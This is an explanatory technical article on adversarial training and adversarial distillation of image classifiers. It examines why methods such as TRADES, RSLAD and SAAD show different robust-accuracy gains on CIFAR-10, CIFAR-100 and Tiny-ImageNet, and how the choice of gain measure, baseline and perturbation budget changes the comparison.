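# Why the gains from adversarial training and distillation differ between image datasets

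## Adversarial training, distillation and the image datasets that test them

Image classifiers are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. With most of them, someone who knows the network can turn a right answer into a wrong one by changing each pixel too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains the network on images altered in this way. In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Researchers combine the two when they want a small network that is hard to fool.

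How much it helps to combine adversarial training with distillation depends heavily on the images. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained small networks on three common datasets with both TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, and RSLAD, a distillation method that adds a robust teacher. On Tiny-ImageNet, the teacher raised robust accuracy, the share of test images a model still classifies correctly under attack, by about eight percentage points (21.42% against 13.33%). Robust accuracy with the teacher was almost the same on CIFAR-100 (22.66% against 22.32%) and about two points lower on CIFAR-10 (44.42% against 46.46%).

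In the same experiments, the advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training follows the opposite pattern, falling from 5.61 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.66 on CIFAR-100 and 2.42 on Tiny-ImageNet. No single ranking of the datasets by room for improvement fits both methods, so an explanation has to start from what each method does.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A network takes an image $x$ with correct class $y$ and returns outputs $f(x)$, one per class. A perturbation $\delta$ succeeds if the highest output in $f(x+\delta)$ belongs to a class other than $y$, and the altered image $x+\delta$ is then called an adversarial example. The definition needs a limit on $\delta$, called the perturbation budget, because otherwise the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. The budgets in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) come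 from the literature and are low enough that the true label should not change.

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an attacker changes three pixel values by +8, −8 and +2 on the usual 0–255 scale. The ℓ∞ size is 8. Researchers rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so they write this as 8/255 (about 0.031). The ℓ2 size is √(64 + 64 + 4) ≈ 11.5, or 0.045 after rescaling.

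The two norms permit different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by 8/255 of its range. Changing them all by that much gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With that ℓ2 budget, the attacker could instead change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Robust accuracy is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the norm and budget.

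A linear model helps explain why such tiny changes matter. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the attacker can raise or lower each value according to the sign of its weight, so that every change moves the score in the same direction. With 3,072 weights of average size 0.01, changes of 0.031 each shift the score by about 0.96. Deep networks are not linear, but over such short distances the sign of the gradient is a good enough guide, and most attacks use it.

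### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst-case loss small. In the form that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, give in their survey, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big],$$

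where $\epsilon$ is the budget and $\ell$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

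$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each pixel value (the gradient), moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects ($\Pi$) any value outside the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ around the original image back to the nearest permitted value. For example, suppose a pixel starts at 100 with no random start, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If its gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses the whole budget in one step.

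The trainer then updates the weights on the attacked images and starts again with the next batch. Ten attack steps add ten forward and backward passes through the network to each weight update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images the model gets right.

TRADES makes the exchange between clean and robust accuracy explicit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into the natural error, which is the share of clean images the model gets wrong, and the boundary error, which comes from images the model gets right but which lie within the budget of a decision boundary. Their loss has one term for each:

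$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(y, f_\theta(x)) + \lambda\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ denotes the class probabilities, and CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The penalty therefore depends only on how much the prediction changes under attack, not on whether it is correct. The weight $\lambda$ (β in many papers) sets how much the penalty counts.

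No single TRADES weight is best in every setting. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, raised the weight from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10 and saw clean accuracy fall from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at a weight of 3. They used 5 for CIFAR-100. Earlier work with a different kind of network had found 5 best on CIFAR-10. A comparison that uses one weight for all datasets may put TRADES at a disadvantage on some of them, making a rival method's gain look larger there.

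*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still uses the TRADES loss. It does so within the leading framework for adversarial training, which adds millions of synthetic images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to the real ones.

### Distillation, with and without attacks

In ordinary classification the training target is a single correct label. A teacher offers more than that. If it gives a photograph of a cat 90% for cat, 9% for dog and almost nothing for truck, the student also learns that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean put this into its standard form in 2015, and their main device was a temperature. A network produces a raw score $z_i$ for each class, and the temperature $\tau$ divides the scores before the network turns them into probabilities:

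$$p_i^{\tau} = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

With scores of 5, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. A temperature of 4 gives 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. The order stays the same but the lesser classes now carry enough weight to influence training. The student $S$ then minimises a mixture of the usual loss and the distance to the teacher $T$:

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\,p_S) + w\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{\tau}\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}\big).$$

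The weight $w$ balances the two terms. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the temperature $\tau$, which shrinks the second term's gradients by roughly the same factor.

Nothing in this loss concerns attacks. A student that copies a robust teacher on clean images alone has no direct reason to copy it in the neighbourhood of those images, which is where an attacker looks. Adversarial distillation therefore puts the student's input under attack while it learns. In general form,

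$$\min_{\theta_S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-w)\,L_{\text{clean}} + w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

with $\delta$ the result of a PGD attack on the student. The teacher sees the clean image and the student has to give the same answer on the attacked one.

Adversarial distillation methods differ in their attack and in their loss term for clean images. In Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), from 2020, the attack tries to raise the student's cross-entropy on the correct label, and the clean term is also cross-entropy on that label. Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), from 2021, does not use the correct label. Its attack pushes the student's output away from the teacher's soft labels, and its clean term also compares the student with the teacher. Later methods change the attack, the weighting of examples or the signal that the student copies.

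TRADES trains a network to match its own clean prediction when under attack, and RSLAD replaces that prediction with the teacher's. TRADES is therefore a sensible baseline, because comparing the two comes close to measuring what the teacher adds. In Lee and Chung's experiments, ARD's margins over TRADES rank the datasets in the same order as RSLAD's, but are lower. ARD scored 4.80 points below TRADES on CIFAR-10, 1.48 below on CIFAR-100 and 6.57 above on Tiny-ImageNet. The cause of this pattern is probably not specific to one loss function.

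Dataset distillation, unlike model distillation, compresses the training images into a few synthetic images. The experiments in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) use between 1 and 50 synthetic images per class.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboards

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might have fooled the model on some of those images. Many defences have appeared more robust than they were because they were tested against weak attacks.

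AutoAttack, a standard test of adversarial robustness, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on the gap between the top scores, so that inflating a model's outputs doesn't weaken the attack. The third is a targeted attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that leads to a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients, so it can catch defences that only scramble the gradient.

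The software tutorial by Croce and colleagues includes a small example that runs only the two PGD attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classifies 46 of the clean images correctly. The cross-entropy attack fools it on 19 of those, and the other attack fools it on one of the remaining 27, which leaves 26 of 50 correct, or 52%. A simple PGD attack on the same images had left accuracy at 58%.

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published models and ranks them. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimisation loop at test time, since these tend to block standard attacks without being more robust. It also records the results of any stronger attacks that people find. A 2024 model that modifies the current CIFAR-10 leader scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but an attack adapted to its design reduced its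 score to 73.10%. A lower-ranked model with an unusual activation function fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square Attack had 30 attempts instead of one.

The leading entries on the four tracks that concern small perturbations, from RobustBench and its software tables, are these:

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 |
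| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | WideResNet-70-16 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | WideResNet-70-16 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | Swin-L |

WideResNets are convolutional networks, and the two numbers in their names give depth and width. Swin-L is a vision transformer, which relates patches of an image to one another. A WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training reaches 94.78% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy under the same ℓ∞ attack.

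These are the best figures on the leaderboard, but not necessarily the best anywhere. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models on the four tracks, the newest from 2024. Wu and colleagues have since reported 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 for the ℓ∞ budget, and 86.06% for the ℓ2 budget, with a vision transformer trained with TRADES and synthetic images. The ImageNet models from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which were trained at a larger scale, are not on the leaderboard.

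Comparisons between figures from individual papers and the leaderboard should also allow for differences in evaluation. Because AutoAttack is slow, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs only three of its four attacks on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, which puts its numbers about half a point above the official ones. That difference matters little for an eight-point gain, but it is larger than the 0.34 points that separate RSLAD from TRADES on CIFAR-100.

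### Six datasets and what changes between them

ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, yet the best ImageNet model on the leaderboard is 17 points more robust than the best CIFAR-100 model. Other differences could explain this gap, so it does not by itself show that more classes improve robustness.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Resolution | Training images | Images per class | Customary ℓ∞ budget |
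|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey | 10 | 28 × 28 | 60,000 | about 6,000 | 0.3 (about 76/255) |
| SVHN | House-number digits | 10 | 32 × 32 | 73,257 | about 7,300, uneven | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects, plants, animals, people | 100 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 | 500 | 8/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Reduced ImageNet pictures | 200 | 64 × 64 | 100,000 | 500 | 8/255 |
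| ImageNet | Photographs of all kinds | 1,000 | usually 224 × 224 | about 1.28 million | about 1,280 | 4/255 |

The perturbation budgets are conventions. Croce and colleagues set the budgets for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Lee and Chung use 8/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the same value on SVHN. MNIST allows a far larger budget because its digits are nearly pure black and white.

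From the top of the table to the bottom, neither the number of classes nor the resolution ever falls. The three datasets with 10 classes have the smallest images and the one with 1,000 has the largest. Anyone who plots robust accuracy against class count across these benchmarks has also, without meaning to, plotted it against resolution. And ImageNet's attacker has half the budget per pixel value that CIFAR-100's has, which by itself could account for much of the paradox. (Even "half the budget" depends on the norm. Moving every value of a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, against 1.74 for a CIFAR image at 8/255.)

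Six datasets are too few to establish statistically which of the table's five numerical properties matters. A linear formula with five slopes and a constant can in general fit any six points exactly, so the datasets could be consistent with almost any answer.

Some pairs of datasets isolate a single factor better than others. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same resolution, perturbation budget and total number of images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and so a tenth as many images per class. A method that does worse on CIFAR-100 may therefore be limited by too few examples per class rather than by the number of classes. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet both have 500 training images per class and the same budget, but Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes, twice as many images in total, and images twice as wide and twice as high. SVHN and CIFAR-10 come closest to isolating the difficulty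 of the images because they have the same number of classes, resolution and budget, though SVHN has nearly 50% more training images and spreads them unevenly across the digits.

The table also leaves out things that researchers change along with the dataset, such as training data and architecture. The CIFAR-10 leader was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 real ones, so the dataset's official size greatly understates how much data that model learned from. WideResNets are at the top of the CIFAR leaderboards, while transformers are at the top of ImageNet's.

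The teacher matters at least as much for distillation. In the comparison that opened this section, Lee and Chung had to use a different teacher on each dataset, whose robust accuracy was 73.71% on CIFAR-10, 42.66% on CIFAR-100 and 31.30% on Tiny-ImageNet. The Tiny-ImageNet student also had a slightly different architecture. They tried other teachers on CIFAR-10 too, and across three of them the same RSLAD student scored from 40.57% to 50.58%. That ten-point spread on a single dataset is about as large as the spread in RSLAD's gain between datasets, which runs from minus two to plus eight points. The differences in gain between datasets may therefore be due as much to the teachers as to the images.

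The better experiments make the change within a single dataset, by dropping classes, shrinking the images or removing training examples. But keeping only 10 of CIFAR-100's classes also cuts the training set from 50,000 images to 5,000. Isolating the effect of class count therefore requires two comparison runs with all 100 classes, one with the same number of images per class and one with the same total number of images.

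## What counts as a gain, and how the choice of measure changes the answer

Even in a perfectly controlled experiment, a claim such as "the method helps more on Tiny-ImageNet" can depend on how the gain is calculated from the accuracies on each dataset. Lee and Chung's results for a single method support three different orderings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet by gain, depending on the scale and the baseline.

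### Five measures

A gain is the change in a stated accuracy measure relative to a stated baseline on the same dataset. Let $b$ be the baseline's robust accuracy, $m$ the new method's and $t$ the teacher's, all in percent and under the same attack. Let $c_m$ be the new method's clean accuracy and $c_{\text{ref}}$ that of a reference model.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Points gained | $m-b$ |
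| Relative gain | $(m-b)/b$ |
| Share of errors removed | $(m-b)/(100-b)$ |
| Share of the teacher–baseline gap closed | $(m-b)/(t-b)$ |
| Clean accuracy lost | $c_{\text{ref}}-c_m$ |

The four measures of robust accuracy have the same numerator, so they give the same answer about whether a method helped, provided the teacher beats the baseline. They can give very different answers about how much it helped. Suppose a method raises robust accuracy from 10% to 15% on one dataset and from 80% to 85% on another. The gain is five points on both, but the relative gain is 50% on the first and about 6% on the second, while the share of errors removed is about 6% on the first and 25% on the second.

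The same increase in accuracy is a larger relative gain when the baseline is weak, but it removes a larger share of the errors when the baseline is strong. Baselines are usually weak on datasets with many classes, so reporting relative gains is likely to make a method look most effective on those datasets.

### One set of results, measured five ways

SAAD, Lee and Chung's distillation method, gives more weight to training images on which attacks against the student also make the teacher less certain. The table compares SAAD with TRADES. The CIFAR-10 column uses Lee and Chung's stronger teacher.

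| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, TRADES | 46.46% | 22.32% | 13.33% |
| Robust accuracy, RSLAD | 44.42% | 22.66% | 21.42% |
| Robust accuracy, SAAD | 50.34% | 27.58% | 23.42% |
| Robust accuracy, teacher | 73.71% | 42.66% | 31.30% |
| **SAAD against TRADES** | | | |
| Points gained | 3.88 | 5.26 | 10.09 |
| Relative gain | 8.4% | 23.6% | 75.7% |
| Share of errors removed | 7.2% | 6.8% | 11.6% |
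| Share of gap closed | 14.2% | 25.9% | 56.1% |
| Clean accuracy lost (points) | −1.57 | −5.74 | −15.10 |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES misclassifies 53.54% of attacked images and SAAD misclassifies 49.66%, so SAAD removes 3.88/53.54, or 7.2%, of the errors. On CIFAR-100, SAAD gains more percentage points than on CIFAR-10 but removes a smaller share of the errors, 6.8%, because the baseline error rate is higher, at 77.68%.

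The reversal may be due to random variation between training runs. Lee and Chung trained each network three times with different random seeds, and the TRADES results on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.57 points. Shifting the TRADES average up or down by that much puts SAAD's share of errors removed between 6.2% and 8.2%, a range that includes the CIFAR-100 figure, so the two datasets are effectively tied on this measure. When the gain is measured in points, CIFAR-100 leads by 1.4, which looks too large to be explained by the seeds.

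Robust accuracy improves most on Tiny-ImageNet by every measure, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure. SAAD's gain there is 1.6 times its gain on CIFAR-10 when measured as the share of errors removed, 2.6 times in percentage points, and nine times relative to the starting accuracy.

RSLAD shows a loss on CIFAR-10 and gains on the other two datasets, whatever scale is used. This difference in sign is therefore more reliable than any ranking by size, although changing the baseline can remove it, as shown below.

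The different teachers, and the different student on Tiny-ImageNet, affect all of these figures. The share of the gap closed is especially sensitive to the teacher. On CIFAR-10, SAAD reached 50.34% robust accuracy with the teacher in the table and 50.35% with a weaker teacher, whose robust accuracy was 63.38%. Although the students were almost equally robust, SAAD closed 14% of the gap with the first teacher and 23% with the weaker one. This measure is useful for comparing methods that use the same teacher, but it can be misleading when the teachers differ.

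### Floors, ceilings and chance

Random guessing is right for 10% of images in CIFAR-10, 1% in CIFAR-100 and 0.5% in Tiny-ImageNet. Robust accuracy can fall below these rates because an attacker looks for changes that produce wrong answers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) report in *Robustness (Python Library)* that an ordinarily trained ImageNet network has 0.04% robust accuracy under an attack budget of 4/255, where guessing would give 0.1%.

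Chance still matters for a different reason. A network that ignores its input and always answers "cat" is impossible to fool, and it has 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet the same trick earns 0.5%. One can correct for this by rescaling accuracy $a$ so that a constant answer scores zero, where $C$ is the number of classes:

$$a' = \frac{a-100/C}{1-1/C}.$$

SAAD's gain on CIFAR-10 then rises from 3.88 points to 4.31, while the other two barely change (to 5.31 and 10.14). The correction therefore accounts for about a quarter of the difference in gain between the two CIFAR datasets. The share of errors removed has an advantage when datasets have different numbers of classes, because the correction divides its numerator and denominator by the same factor and so leaves it unchanged.

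Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so in practice its ceiling is below 100%. A model that misclassifies an unaltered image also fails on it under attack, because any perturbation budget allows the attacker to leave the image unchanged. One can therefore split each gain in robust accuracy into changes in natural error and in boundary error, the two parts that TRADES separates.

| Change from TRADES to SAAD, in points | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
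|---|---|---|---|
| Natural error | −1.57 | −5.74 | −15.10 |
| Boundary error | −2.31 | +0.48 | +5.01 |
| Total robust error | −3.88 | −5.26 | −10.09 |

On CIFAR-10, more than half of SAAD's gain comes from images on which the attack no longer succeeds. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack succeeds on more images than before (33.7% of the test set, up from 28.7%), and the entire net gain comes from better classification of unattacked images. RSLAD's eight-point gain on Tiny-ImageNet also comes entirely from lower natural error, which fell by 11.12 points while boundary error rose by 3.03.

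The Tiny-ImageNet gain is still real. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, 41% were still classified correctly under attack with SAAD, compared with 32% with TRADES. But TRADES had only 42.06% clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, below the 45.71% of plain adversarial training, so a teacher could help a lot in ways that have little to do with attacks.

Gains in percentage points shrink for all methods near the top of a leaderboard. The models in third to fifth place on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track have robust accuracies of 71.59%, 71.07% and 70.69%. At that level, one more point removes about 3.5% of the remaining errors, three times the share it removes for TRADES on Tiny-ImageNet.

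### The choice of baseline

Measured against plain adversarial training instead of TRADES, SAAD gains 12.51 points on Tiny-ImageNet, 9.49 on CIFAR-10 and 8.92 on CIFAR-100, which now has the smallest gain. But SAAD removes the largest share of errors on CIFAR-10 (16.0%), followed by Tiny-ImageNet (14.0%) and CIFAR-100 (11.0%). The change of baseline also turns RSLAD's loss on CIFAR-10 into a gain of 3.57 points.

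Much of this comes down to when training stops. Adversarially trained networks are prone to robust overfitting, a fall in robust test accuracy late in training while robust training accuracy keeps rising. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives results for the same architecture that Lee and Chung used on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18), both at the best point in training and at the end:

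| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.85% | 41.62% |
| TRADES | 48.86% | 46.73% |
| Advantage of TRADES (points) | 1.01 | 5.11 |

Lee and Chung's own baselines, 40.85% and 46.46%, are close to the final values, so they probably evaluated their networks at the end of training. If so, most of the 5.61-point advantage they found for TRADES over plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 may be resistance to overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) had already reported that plain adversarial training matches TRADES if one stops it early. (That comparison picked the stopping point on the test set, which leaks test information, as the paper itself points out. A separate validation set avoids the problem.)

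RSLAD's two-point deficit on CIFAR-10 may have a similar cause. With the teacher in the table, its student's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell 5.44 points between its best and final checkpoints. TRADES fell 2.77 points under a 10-step attack in the 2021 experiments. Comparing the methods at their best checkpoints might well erase RSLAD's deficit, although this estimate combines results from two papers that used different attacks.

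SAAD's implementation, unlike those of the baselines, also averages the network's weights over the later epochs of training, which tends to improve robustness by itself. When Lee and Chung gave the rival distillation methods the same averaging, on CIFAR-10 with the weaker teacher, RSLAD rose from 40.57% to 46.60%, and SAAD's lead over it fell from 9.78 points to 3.75. They did not report TRADES with averaging. Averaging therefore accounts for an unknown part of SAAD's 3.88-point gain over TRADES, and these results don't show whether that part is the same on all three datasets.

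Details that papers rarely discuss can matter this much. In 2021, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compared the settings behind two well-known CIFAR-10 implementations, which differed in weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the random start of the attack and how one type of layer behaved during the attack. These differences could shift robust accuracy by about 5%. SAAD's gain over TRADES is smaller than this shift on CIFAR-10 and about the same size on CIFAR-100, so a baseline taken from another paper is nearly useless for measuring such gains.

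### The cost in clean accuracy

SAAD's figures for clean accuracy lost are negative because it is more accurate than TRADES on clean images, but both are less accurate on those images than a network trained without adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel calculated this loss for the 186 RobustBench models, using several references for the accuracy of ordinary training. One reference is the published clean accuracy of the same architecture. Where none was available, Bunzel used a related architecture, so 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. Other references come from public leaderboards for ordinary classification.

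| Mean clean accuracy lost, in points | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against matched architecture | 7.6 (96 models) | 17.5 (38 models) | 8.5 (30 models) |
| Exact matches only | 7.9 (41 models) | 14.0 (10 models) | 8.5 (30 models) |
| Against median leaderboard entry | 11.4 | 24.3 | 9.5 |
| Against best leaderboard entry | 12.0 | 29.5 | 17.9 |

(These figures come from the paper's tables. Its figure captions contradict them, for instance by saying that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy when the tables give a mean of 87.49%.)

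CIFAR-100 has the largest drop in every row. ImageNet's drop is about a point larger than CIFAR-10's when measured against matched architectures, six points larger against the best entry, and two points smaller against the median. The comparison depends on the reference because ImageNet's leaderboard entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the median is far below the top.

Of these references, matched architectures best isolate the effect of adversarial training, but the CIFAR matches need caution because some are only approximate. Bunzel paired WideResNet-70-16, a very large network common among robust models, with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10. The still shallower WideResNet-28-10 has a published accuracy of 96.0%. A normally trained WideResNet-70-16 would probably beat the WideResNet-40-8, in which case the approximate matches understate the accuracy lost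 to adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the loss is smaller among the exact matches than in the full set, which suggests the approximate matches overstate it. But there are only ten exact matches, and they are different models from the rest, so the difference may not come from the substitutions. A loss of 14 to 17.5 points seems a fair summary for CIFAR-100.

The choice of scale matters here too. Judging by the means, robust models make roughly two and a half times as many errors on clean images as matched ordinary models on CIFAR-10, about twice as many on CIFAR-100 and one and a half times as many on ImageNet. The relative increase is largest on CIFAR-10 because ordinary networks make so few errors there.

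### Unequal perturbation budgets

The 8.5 points lost on ImageNet also bring less protection, because its models only have to withstand changes of 4/255. Two older sets of experiments show how doubling that limit affects a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In Engstrom and colleagues' results, clean accuracy falls from 76.13% with ordinary training to 62.42% with adversarial training at 4/255 and 47.91% at 8/255. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports 75.80%, 63.86% and 54.53%. The loss is therefore 12 to 14 points at 4/255 and 21 to 28 points at 8/255, or 1.8 to 2.1 times as much.

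If the same ratio held for the models in *VanillaBench*, ImageNet models would lose around 15 to 18 points of accuracy at 8/255, about the same as CIFAR-100 models. The ratio may well not hold, since many of the newer models use quite different architectures. Still, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 probably look similar only because their perturbation budgets differ.

Robust accuracy changes just as much. Engstrom and colleagues' network has about 33.4% robust accuracy when they train and test it at 4/255, and 19.5% when they do both at 8/255. A similar drop would remove most or all of the best ImageNet model's 17-point lead over the best CIFAR-100 model. If the larger budget took the same 13.9 points from the ImageNet model, its accuracy would fall to about 46% and its lead to three points. If it took the same proportion instead, the model would fall to about 35% and trail by eight points. The data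 don't show which assumption is better.

The test budget can also determine whether a method seems to work. The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 is 14.5 points less accurate on clean images than the one trained at 4/255. It is no more robust when both are tested at 4/255, but nearly seven points more robust when they are tested at 8/255.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) found the same kind of reversal between training methods on CIFAR-10. It compared small adversarially trained networks with networks trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The provable method was 5 points less robust at 1/255, but 11 points more robust at 4/255 and 19 points more robust at 8/255.

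One remedy is to treat robust accuracy as a curve. Write $\rho(\varepsilon)$ for the share of test images that a model still gets right at budget $\varepsilon$. The gain is then a curve as well,

$$G(\varepsilon)=\rho_m(\varepsilon)-\rho_b(\varepsilon),$$

and $G(0)$ is the change in clean accuracy, so the benefit and the cost appear on one graph.

The ranking of recent models still depends on the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at a range of budgets. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. The paper found only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves cross above the standard budget, so most of the changes in rank under that norm happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy counts for more.

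Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area obtained by choosing the most robust model separately for each image. A CIFAR-10 model that trails two others by 1.3 points at 8/255 ranks first on this index. The index removes the need to pick a budget within a dataset, but its scores are not comparable across datasets because each depends on which other models are in the pool.

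Comparing datasets fairly requires some idea of what counts as a small change in each. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes. It was 0.88 in their MNIST sample, 0.27 for both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. A budget of 8/255 is about 12% of that distance on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet but 45% on the traffic signs. By this measure, Lee and Chung's use of the same budget on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet is reasonable. Risse and colleagues did not measure CIFAR-100 or full-size ImageNet, so we can't tell from their distances whether 4/255 on ImageNet is equivalent to 8/255 on CIFAR-100.

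## Number of classes and adversarial robustness

The number of classes is the simplest explanation for the differences between datasets. Each extra class gives the attacker another wrong answer to aim for, so robust accuracy should fall as the number of classes grows. It does in most experiments, but by much less than we would expect from the simplest version of this argument. We also cannot infer from a lower robust accuracy whether a method's gain will be larger or smaller.

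### The rival-class argument

Let $f_k(x)$ be the score that a network gives to class $k$. Its prediction for an image $x$ with correct class $y$ is robust if

$$f_y(x+\delta) > f_j(x+\delta)\quad\text{for every rival } j\neq y \text{ and every } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon.$$

The argument has three premises:

1. A robust prediction has to beat every rival class throughout the perturbation budget.
2. With $C$ classes, each image has $C-1$ rivals.
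3. Each new rival comes within the attacker's reach on some images that were safe from all the others.

Robust accuracy therefore falls as $C$ grows. The first two premises are true by definition, so everything depends on the third.

If an attack can change the prediction to each wrong class on 1% of images, independently of the other classes, robust accuracy with $C$ classes is $0.99^{C-1}$, or 91% for 10 classes and 37% for 100. These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. If the attack could reach every wrong class on the same 1% of images, robust accuracy would be 99% with any number of classes. If it could reach at most one wrong class per image, robust accuracy would be 91% with 10 classes and 1% with 100.

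Real networks are far from the independent case. Lee and Chung's TRADES networks had 46.46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 22.32% on CIFAR-100. If the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 were independent, an attack would have to be able to reach each one on about 8.2% of images to produce the first figure. At the same rate, 99 independent wrong classes would leave a robust accuracy of only 0.02% on CIFAR-100. The actual 22.32% corresponds to only about 18 such classes. Either most wrong classes in CIFAR-100 are hard to reach from most images, or the same images are vulnerable to many classes, and there is evidence for both explanations.

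### Similar classes are the main rivals

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, trained networks on six datasets and recorded which wrong classes the networks assigned to attacked images. The errors fell mostly within groups of similar classes. On SVHN, attacks often made the networks mistake a 6 for an 8 or the reverse. On STL-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles much like CIFAR-10's, attacks almost never made them mistake a dog for a truck.

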